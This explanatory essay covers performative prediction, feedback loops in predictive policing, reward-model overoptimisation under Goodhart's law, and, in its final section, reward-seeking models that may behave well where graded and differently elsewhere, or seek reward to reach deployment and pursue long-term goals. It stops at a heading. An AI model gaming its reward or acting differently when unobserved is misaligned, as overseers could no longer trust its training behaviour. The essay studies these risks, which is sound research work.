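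- *Smoothness* (β) limits how much the data affect the slope of the loss. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β.

If we release each of any two models and retrain it on the data it produces, the two new models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. When εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point. That model is *performatively stable*, which means that retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. In the watch-time example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1.

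Perdomo's team also showed that retraining can diverge, though it need not, if any one of the assumptions fails.

Farina and Perdomo call the assumed limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice". One reason is that people often act on a threshold. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk of an illness is above 50%, and that 80% of patients fall ill without treatment and 20% with it. If the system predicts 80%, doctors treat everyone and 20% fall ill. Retraining lowers the prediction to 20%, so doctors stop treating patients and 80% fall ill. Retraining again raises the prediction to 80%, so the predictions alternate for ever and no single prediction is stable.

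Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. In the example, the system could predict slightly more than 50% for half the patients and slightly less for the other half. Half the patients then fall ill, and no fixed prediction would have fitted the resulting data noticeably better. For losses with the right shape, such a mixture always exists, however strongly the model influences people. But the mixture is stable only in terms of prediction error. Treating everyone would have left 20% of patients ill instead of 50%.

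Their new algorithm finds a stable mixture with far fewer releases than earlier methods. They think the number of releases matters most because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number needed still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. That is manageable for a credit score with ten inputs, but a language model would need billions of releases.

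### A stable model can be the worst one

Retraining fits the next model to the latest data without accounting for how that model will change the data. Suppose a platform chooses an amount θ of promotion for a video. Promotion costs θ²/2 and earns zθ, where z is the audience's interest. Because promotion creates interest, z averages 0.8θ.

At θ = 10, interest is 8 and profit is 80 − 50 = 30. An analyst who treats interest as fixed at 8 will calculate that θ = 8 is better, with an expected profit of 32. But when the platform cuts promotion to 8, interest falls to 6.4 and profit to 19.2. Another round of the same reasoning lowers profit to 12.3. Each change looks like an improvement on the current data, but together they lead to a stable endpoint with no promotion and no profit, which is the lowest point on the platform's profit curve.

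A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss on the data it produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on its own data whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. Here β and γ are both 1, so ε = 0.8 falls in that range. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), a predictor can also have the highest possible loss even when it is calibrated to the outcomes it causes, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often those outcomes occur.

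Anyone who claims that retraining "corrects" a system therefore needs to say whether they mean that retraining converges, gives accurate predictions or leads to good outcomes, because the convergence condition guarantees only that it converges.

### When the influence is strong

Hardt argues that retraining can work even if a model's influence is large, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In the watch-time example that part is the 10 minutes, which might reflect the quality of the video. The developer also has to *regularise*, which means adding a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the equation becomes

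next θ = (10 + εθ)/(1 + δ)

and retraining converges if the size of ε is below 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the runaway process now settles at 33.3. The forecast is wrong, since people watch for 50 minutes on average when the system predicts 33.3. But a second video with a quality of 5 settles at 16.7, so the ranking is right, and a recommender system mainly needs the ranking.

Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, repeated optimisation eventually settles on quality. That holds if promotion helps every video equally, but under his paper's formula for unequal effects, the result can reverse. For example, a documentary might have a quality of 10 and an ε (how strongly it responds to promotion) of 0.5, and a sensational clip a quality of 8 and an ε of 1.2. With the same penalty, the documentary's score settles at 10 and the clip's at 26.7.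 The system then scores the clip higher because it responds more to promotion, even though its quality is lower.

Hardt also shows how a developer could measure ε. With no penalty, the predictions 0, 10 and 22 rise by 10 and then by 12, so ε is 12/10, or 1.2. Two rounds of retraining are enough if the audience's tastes don't change between them and each round has enough data to keep chance errors small.

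### A feedback loop with chance in it

A system can also influence its training data without changing outcomes, by determining which ones people record. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police departments send patrols there. The patrols then add the crimes they find to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn in which red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A and black balls for crimes recorded in district B.

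1. Each day, draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the only patrol to the district of that colour.
3. The patrol finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
4. If it finds one, add a ball of the same colour. Otherwise, leave the urn as it is.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a random value rather than the 50% that would reflect the equal crime rates. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, district A's final share will usually be between 29% and 71%. With hundreds of balls at the start, the split hardly moves, so a city whose old records are lopsided will keep a lopsided patrol pattern.

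If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B is certain to approach 100%. Patrols in B find crimes a little more often, so B's share of the urn tends to rise. That sends more patrols to B, and nothing in the model offsets this.

That theorem does not establish how long convergence takes. Leaving chance aside, whenever the number of black balls multiplies by some factor, the number of red balls multiplies by that factor to the power 10/11. If the two numbers start equal, the black balls must multiply by 2 to the power 11, or 2,048, before there are half as many red balls as black. Starting from ten of each colour, with one patrol a day, this would take about 800 years. A larger gap between the rates or a shorter memory speeds it up. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug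 incidents a day, and removed 1% of the balls at random each day to imitate software that trains on recent records. Over 1,000 days the patrols converged on the first district, although it had only 56.7% of the incidents.

Police also learn of crimes from the public, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign's team added these reports to the urn and derived a formula for the final split of patrols. The table shows its results for the districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%. If patrols were proportional to crime, A would get 47.6% of them.

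| Weight of public reports in the data | District A's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that public reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it. For these two districts, though, giving public reports a weight of 50% removes nearly all of it. How much distortion remains therefore depends heavily on that weight, which may be high in practice. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier simulated a feedback loop driven by drug arrests in Oakland. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reply in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that most systems of this kind use crimes reported mainly by the public, such as burglary, and not arrests.

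The table also assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used each district's rate of reporting. Two forecasting models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police. Using public reports can therefore stop the runaway process but still send patrols to the wrong places.

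Ensign's team proposed a correction for crimes that patrols discover. After a patrol finds a crime, they draw a second ball from the urn and add the new record only if that ball has the other colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department keeps only 10% of the crimes found there and 90% of those found in B. The discarded records offset the extra patrols, so the urn converges on the true ratio of crime rates. A department could filter its data this way without altering the software. When the team tried the correction in a simulation of PredPol, a widely used program, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio. The correction relies on patrols finding crime at the true rate in both districts, and the team warn that it might fail otherwise.

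### Choosing the form of the model

One of the three choices in these examples is whether to model a single round of retraining or several. Starting from a prediction of zero, the first retraining gives 10 whether ε is 0.5 or 1.2, so one round cannot show whether the predictions will settle or grow without limit. One round is enough for claims about immediate effects, but a claim about a feedback loop needs at least two.

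A modeller also has to decide whether to include chance. In a model that tracks only averages, two districts with equal crime rates and equal records always get equal patrols. The urn model includes chance, so although patrols are split equally on average over many cities, almost every individual city ends up with an unequal split. Similarly, Hardt's equation has no sampling error, so in it a language model trained only on its own output never changes. With finite samples, the language model drifts.

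Sampling error accumulates even when retraining converges. In the watch-time equation, each round adds a new sampling error and passes on ε times the old one, so the variance of the prediction approaches 1/(1 − ε²) times the variance from one round's sampling. With ε = 0.9 that is about 5.3 times as large, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the latest data alone would contain the stable value only about 61% of the time. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version of this correction and tests it on a simulated school programme and on a router for language models, whose choices affect which responses the developer samples and so what the router learns from next. In both, the usual intervals could miss the stable point far too often.

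The third choice is between solving equations and running a simulation. The urn formula covers every pair of crime rates and any length of time, but only two districts. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing with real crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with many past crimes. They ran the comparison in eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and the use of public reports. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was on average the most accurate method in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in police allocation in five, but its bias grew faster. In some settings patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what an earlier simulation of Oakland had found.

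A two-district equation could not have shown which neighbourhoods Baltimore's records favour. But the simulation stops at day 300, so it cannot show whether PredPol's bias would later exceed that of the older method. Simulations also make it easy to misidentify a cause. Semsar and colleagues criticise a 2022 study that blamed the forecasting model for the hot spots that formed. Its researchers removed the feedback by changing the data rather than the model, and they sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas, which could concentrate patrols by itself.

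### What the urn leaves out

Supporters of predictive policing say that patrols deter crime. In the urn model, each district's crime rate is fixed, so patrols can find crime but not prevent it. The Baltimore simulation has the same limitation because it replays a fixed list of crimes. Neither model is evidence against the view that deterrence would correct the loop, because both assume no deterrence.

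Including the effect of patrols on crime takes one more number, the fraction k by which a district's crime rate falls when it gets every patrol. We assume that half the patrols cut it by k/2. Without patrols, the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If k is above 1/11, or about 9%, the runaway process stops even when the data contain no public reports. Sending all the patrols to B would push its crime rate below A's, and the balance of new records would shift back towards A. A ends up with 29% of the patrols at k = 20% and 43% at k = 50%. In general, k has to exceed the gap between the two unpatrolled crime rates divided by the higher rate, which is about 24% for the two Oakland districts.

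The evidence on deterrence is weak. In a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, officers received a daily map of twenty target areas, drawn up by either an algorithm or a crime analyst. Brantingham and colleagues report that, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that several of the original study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. These figures are not estimates of k, which concerns moving all the patrols to one district, but they give little reason to assume that k is large.

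Brantingham's team also used the Los Angeles trial to look for racial bias. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but so much more crime occurred there that arrests per crime stayed the same in two divisions and fell in the third. This is good evidence that the algorithm's maps did not immediately skew arrests more than the analysts' maps did. It is much weaker evidence about feedback, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both.

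## Finding the quantity that changes the answer: optimising a flawed measure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made a remark about monetary policy that others later condensed into Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People who work on AI often take this to mean that optimising any proxy hard enough will ruin the goal behind it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) defend a strong version, arguing that under strong optimisation the developer's goal will plausibly, by default, start to get worse as the proxy improves, and that nobody can predict the point at which this begins. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

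Others are more hopeful and think a flawed proxy still gives good results if optimisation stays modest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting optimisation as the main purpose of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the reward model's errors should be small near the starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of how training goes wrong. Early on, a higher score goes with better quality, but this link breaks down when the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from.

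Neither claim specifies the proxy's errors, and a small model shows that the answer depends on them.

### Overoptimisation in reward models

The dispute goes back to an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The experiment needed a very large number of labels, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation increased, a decline the researchers called *overoptimisation*.

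For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the formula

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and is back to its starting value where ln d = α/β. The second point is e (about 2.7) times as far out as the first, so the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

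A developer who knew α and β could stop at the peak. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. The formula is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits training methods with no separate reward model, with GPT-4's comparisons as the gold standard, but a quadratic curve in d had about the same error.

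Fitted curves describe what happened in these experiments. They don't explain why the gold score turned down, or whether it always would.

### Splitting the proxy into goal and error

The smallest model of the problem is an equation:

proxy = goal + error

Suppose that the goal and the error vary independently across a model's outputs, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An output with a proxy score of 6 is very rare, and on average the goal and the error contribute equally to it, so the expected goal is 3. At a score of 20, the expected goal is 10. On average, half of every gain in the score comes from error, but the expected goal keeps rising without limit as the score rises.

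The result depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The table gives the expected value of the goal at three proxy scores for four kinds of independent error. The goal is normally distributed with variance 1 in every case.

| Distribution of the error | Variance of the error | Score of 3 | Score of 6 | Score of 20 | As the score keeps rising |
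|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 10 | grows without limit |
| Normal | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 5.0 | grows without limit |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | levels off at 1 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 3 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | returns to 0 |

When errors are normally distributed, a high score probably reflects a moderately large error combined with a moderately high value of the goal, because an enormous error is so improbable. When errors are heavy-tailed, a high score more likely comes from one enormous error while the goal's value is about average, so outputs that score 20 are hardly better than outputs picked at random.

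Of the two errors with variance 3, the heavy-tailed one does less harm than the normal one at a score of 3. Anyone who tested both proxies on ordinary outputs could therefore prefer the one that fails under strong optimisation. Reducing the variance of a normal error raises the expected goal at every score, but it does not change whether the expected goal keeps rising with the score. The tail of the error is thus a quantity that changes the answer, at least while the error is independent of the goal.

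Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of these results for a procedure that keeps only outputs above some threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, the expected goal returns to its starting average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail thins faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper bound, the expected goal grows without limit. A Laplace error is light-tailed, but its tail thins only exponentially, so its row in the table levels off.

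### The price of a high score

Whether a KL penalty helps depends on how much divergence from the starting model a higher score requires. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so the mean error is 2. The starting model then has only a one in 100 million chance of producing an error above 10,000.

Now suppose that training raises this probability to 0.001 and leaves everything else in proportion. Errors above 10,000 average 20,000, so the mean error rises by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. The cost in KL divergence is

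0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99999999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats

This is tiny compared with picking the better of two samples, which can produce a KL divergence of up to 0.19 nats. Moving further into the tail achieves the same gain with even less divergence. Putting a probability of 0.00001 on errors above a million also raises the mean by 20, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

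If the error instead has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the smallest change in KL divergence that raises its mean by 20 is to stretch it into an exponential distribution with mean 21. The divergence is then 21 − 1 − ln 21, or about 17 nats, the same as from picking the best of some 60 million samples. A KL penalty that would easily prevent this change would have almost no effect on the change in the heavy-tailed case.

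Kwa and colleagues turn this contrast into theorems about language models. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the goal is light-tailed, a policy within a small KL limit can hardly change the goal's average. The proxy score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the goal stays near its starting value, which the paper calls *catastrophic Goodhart*. This part of the argument does not require the error to be independent of the goal.

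The hopeful result does require the goal and the error to be independent. If they are also light-tailed and the goal has no upper bound, then by the theorem the expected goal grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales. If the goal and the error are normally distributed with variance 1, this raises the average of each to 1/β, with a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. When β is one third, the goal reaches 3 and the proxy reaches 6 at 9 nats. The goal rises with the square root of the KL divergence, much like the early part of the curve from 2022, but this model has no downturn.

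The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, the proxy score and the KL divergence would both grow very large, and the goal might still rise. But they consider a bad outcome likely if the developer adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a fixed target.

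The researchers also produced such a failure on purpose by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a KL target of 0.5. An ordinary reward model stood in for the true goal, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many uses of "the". Later it used the word a very large number of times, and the proxy score passed a billion. The researchers point out that capping the reward would have prevented this, but capping causes problems where extreme values are real. In their example, a trading system rewarded for profit would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

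Another possible remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can put more weight on large increases in probability. In the example with errors above 10,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 for the KL divergence, and raising the threshold to a million does not lower it. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the proxy score for a class of heavy tails somewhat thinner than the 1/t² tail used here.

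Best-of-n sampling can't make any output more than n times as likely. If the starting model produces an output once in 100 million responses, best-of-100 produces it at most once in a million. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that the expected proxy score under best-of-n grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. This limits the most extreme failures, but performance on the actual goal can still fall.

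### Errors that depend on the goal

Optimising a flawed measure can make average performance on the goal worse than no optimisation only if the error is related to the goal. If the two are independent, then for any given size of error, an output that does better on the goal also gets a higher score, so favouring high scores either raises the average or leaves it unchanged. Heavy-tailed error wastes the optimisation effort but doesn't lower the average.

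Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the hopeful result fails because the error depends on the goal, even though every distribution is light-tailed. The goal is normal with variance 1. If an output's goal lies between −1 and 1, its error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise its error is zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of the goal. But a mediocre output with a large positive error is far more common than an excellent output, so a score of 6 now implies an expected goal of about 0.4 instead of 3. The paper says the expected goal tends to zero as the score rises, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because outputs near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. With either limit, the expected goal does not keep growing with the score.

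In this example, the size of the errors varies with the quality of the output. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study the same effect for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. The reward model gives right answers normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more.

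| Answers kept | Share that are right |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Scores above 1 | 66% |
| Scores above 3 | 50% |
| Scores above 4 | 26% |
| Scores above 6 | 1% |

This is overoptimisation with no heavy tails at all. Moderate selection helps and strong selection is worse than none. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies very roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when n is about

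exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

For the numbers above, the formula gives an n of about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead of 1.5, it gives about 270,000. Yano and colleagues offer the formula as a rough scale, not the exact best n. Even so, a change in spread that few tests would detect can determine whether the downturn starts almost immediately or never matters in practice.

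Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption of independence. They separate four outcomes that people tend to run together:

- *No Goodhart effect.* The proxy remains correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its highest possible value.
- *Benign.* The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its highest value.
- *Weak.* The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
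- *Strong.* The expected goal falls to its lowest possible value.

In the table of error distributions, both normal rows are benign, and the Laplace and Student's t rows are weak. In the normal rows, the correlation fades because outputs above a very high threshold have almost the same score, and the small remaining differences carry little information. The law in its popular wording, that a target ceases to be a good measure, is therefore true even when the goal does as well as anyone could wish.

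Majka and El-Mhamdi first assume that the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the proxy score is high, the expected goal is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. They prove that the goal rises without limit if its variance is larger than the error's, whatever the covariance. This condition guarantees that the numerator, which is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, is positive. Without the condition, it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so a score of 6 implies an expected goal of −1.5, and the goal falls from the start. With jointly normal variables, the expected goal cannot rise and then fall, because it is a straight line in the score.

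Majka and El-Mhamdi overgeneralise when they conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if the goal and the error are both light-tailed. This holds for jointly normal variables under their condition, but in the example with errors only in the mediocre range, both variables are also light-tailed and dependence stops the goal from rising.

Their second case combines a heavy-tailed error with an exponentially distributed goal that has a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. They link the two so that the largest errors occur on outputs with the lowest goal values. Optimisation then drives the goal to zero, which is the strong effect. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t, outputs that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.01. If the chance is 1/t², the average is about 0.0001. The lighter tail lowers the goal more, the reverse of what happens with independent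 errors, because in this construction a lighter tail also ties large errors more closely to low goal values. The tail alone therefore does not determine the result when the error depends on the goal, though this is no reason to prefer heavy tails in general.

### Looking for heavy tails

Whether a real reward model has heavy-tailed errors is an empirical matter. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They took two kinds of sample:

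- 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, which they scored with both models.
- 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which the chat model Llama 7B-chat wrote and Starling scored.

They then used two standard checks. A probability plot compares the sorted scores with those expected from a normal or an exponential distribution. The Hill estimator averages how far the highest scores exceed a cut-off on a logarithmic scale. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should stay near a constant (one fifth for 1/t⁵) as the cut-off varies.

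The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores on text that Llama wrote, where the Hill estimate did not settle. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, but the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over only part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama text because nobody starts training from a model that writes random tokens.

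Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also ran a search algorithm that looks for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.2377 on Starling, against an average of 0.3329 for Llama's ordinary text. The natural logarithm of its probability under Llama is about −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats. The paper reports an average reward gain of 0.02571, but its own formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. The lower figure slightly strengthens the paper's point that the search found no way to reach an enormous score with a small KL divergence. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the top one in 600,000 or so of Llama's ordinary outputs, which would raise the reward far more.

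This evidence suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. The researchers could observe only the proxy score, the sum of the goal and the error. A heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error could cancel and leave a light-tailed score, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. Sample size is a more practical limit. In the worked example, the starting model produced the damaging outputs once in 100 million responses, so a sample of 16,000 would have about a 0.02% chance of containing one. The search algorithm looked further into the tail, but it covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

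Light tails also make the 2022 results harder to explain, because the gold score should not have fallen if errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on the goal, so that outputs with very high errors also tend to be bad. Alternatively, they say, better search methods might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the reward models in the 2022 study may have had heavy-tailed errors that open ones lack.

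### Measuring the top of the ranking

More recent studies measure the relation between score and quality directly. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so its result depends on how good the outputs are at each rank, especially the highest. With n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the ranking. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that the average quality of the selected responses can fall as n grows only if quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

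They also work out what happens when the goal has a maximum, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. Quality at the top of the ranking approaches the maximum with independent normal errors, falls back to the average with heavy-tailed errors, and levels off below the maximum with Laplace errors. For instance, if half of the answers are right, right answers get one extra point, and the Laplace error has a scale of 1, selection can't raise the share of right answers above 73%. If normal errors vary most on the worst outputs, selection can bring quality below the average, as in the example with right and wrong answers.

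Gui and colleagues then applied this to public data from 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five kinds of task. Each prompt had 32 responses whose correctness a program could check. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were correct at least as often, on average, as the full set of 32. All six exceptions were in writing code.

For Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three other reward models, the share fell from the start. Compared with picking at random, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered it by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. Starling-7B is from the same family as the model whose scores on chat text had looked safely light-tailed.

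So the shape of the scores is a poor guide. Gui and colleagues tested how well various measurements could predict which combinations would benefit from a cap on n, using half the data to predict and the other half to check. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.355 for the spread of the highest scores and 0.983 for the quality of the top four responses. Ordinary ranking accuracy, meaning how often a reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one, was almost as good at 0.972. That suggests that a reward model which fails at the top of its ranking usually ranks badly elsewhere too. But in one of their simulations, a proxy with a ranking accuracy of 0.828 still failed.

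They also generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with newer reward models. With the Skywork model built on Qwen3-4B, accuracy was highest at n = 256. With Tulu-3 8B, it peaked at n = 64, and the later drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Tulu failed clearly when the researchers gave it the answers without the questions, with accuracy peaking at n = 4 and falling 6 points by n = 256. The change in input format may be partly responsible, because the failure disappeared when they kept the format and masked the question.

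Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report overoptimisation more often than Gui and colleagues do, perhaps because they used larger values of n and mostly smaller reward models. They tested four reward models with between 1.4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with n up to 1,024. Accuracy typically rose and then fell as n increased. They also applied a Hill estimator to each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy, so a single label for a reward model can be misleading. Their estimates can't be compared with those for Pythia and Starling, because Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to a maximum of 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum, while Kwa and colleagues call it heavy when a few scores lie extremely far beyond the rest.

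### What has to be measured each time

The effect of optimising a proxy depends on its errors. If the errors are normal and independent of the goal, the goal keeps rising as the proxy is pushed harder, so hard optimisation doesn't always ruin the goal. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a modest limit doesn't keep the result good, because even 0.01 nats can produce an enormous and worthless score. A modest limit also fails for reward models such as Starling-7B on code, where picking the higher-scoring of two programs is already a mistake. These results are proved mathematically or measured directly, so more argument about Goodhart's law won't change them.

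Maier and colleagues are right that a developer cannot rule out a breaking point by testing. Gui and colleagues prove that a rare heavy-tailed component can leave the whole observed curve unchanged and still pull the goal back to its average later. In their simulations, a Student's t error with 30 degrees of freedom looked harmless up to n = 512, although it must eventually bring the goal back down. But it does not follow that the strong effect is the default, because it requires large errors to fall mainly on the worst outputs, and none of the theorems shows how common this is in trained systems.

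A developer can find out how good the highest-scoring outputs are under the amount of pressure they intend to apply. This requires checking quality without using the proxy, separately for each task, and drawing enough samples. A test with 32 responses per prompt supports conclusions about best-of-32 but is weak evidence about best-of-1,000. Gui and colleagues used such a test to choose a cap on n for each combination of task and reward model. In the six combinations where the top four responses were worse than average, the cap raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32.

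Reinforcement learning is harder to test in this way because it can make outputs common that the starting model would almost never have produced. Samples taken before training may contain none of these outputs, so the developer has to keep checking new samples as training goes on. A program can check outputs for mathematics and code, but someone has to judge them for goals such as honesty. The most important outputs to judge are those that a reward model trained on human judgements has already overrated.

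## Modelling selection in training: reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can change how a model reasons as well as what it produces. When a language model repairs a program, for example, its written reasoning may be about what the user needs or about what the automatic tests will check. Either can lead to the same code and the same reward. A model is *reward-seeking* if it habitually reasons about how its output will be scored and acts on that reasoning. Such a model may behave well where it expects grading and differently elsewhere, so people argue about whether training tends to produce such models.

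### Reward as a goal or as a chisel

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, and some researchers expect capable systems to pursue it. Alex Turner disagreed in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and so "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If an AI earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens habits such as picking up trash when it comes into view. Training strengthens thoughts about the reward itself only if the system already has them and acts on them.

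According to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One reply argues that Turner's claim fails even for the algorithms he had in mind, because training can produce a system that runs its own learning process. Turner qualified his view in a 2025 note. He wrote that he had not understood how pre-training would let a language model have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts.

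People on several sides of the argument cite evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this as evidence that developers will not get the goals they train for. Turner takes it as evidence that selecting for reward need not produce systems that want reward. Others reply that training is more like selective breeding, because developers choose the tasks and rewards much as breeders chose which dogs to keep. They point out that most dogs are gentle with people. Breeders also had to wait for useful mutations, whereas training adjusts every weight directly.

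Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put the selection argument in a more careful form in December 2025. Their *behavioural selection model* treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, the kinds of reasoning or motivation that drive a model's behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. Several patterns could do equally well. A system might want reward for its own sake, want it as a way to reach deployment and pursue some long-term goal there, or have a collection of narrow habits that happen to score well. These systems could behave identically in training but very differently after release.

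One of the two later described what the model leaves out. It omits the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might be their main cause, and many of the concrete ways a motive could arise. Motives may also change after release, once AI systems have better memory and can influence one another. Even within training, the model describes only in words which patterns selection should favour. It gives no rates, so it cannot show whether a rare pattern would take over within a realistic amount of training.

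### Two kinds of reasoning

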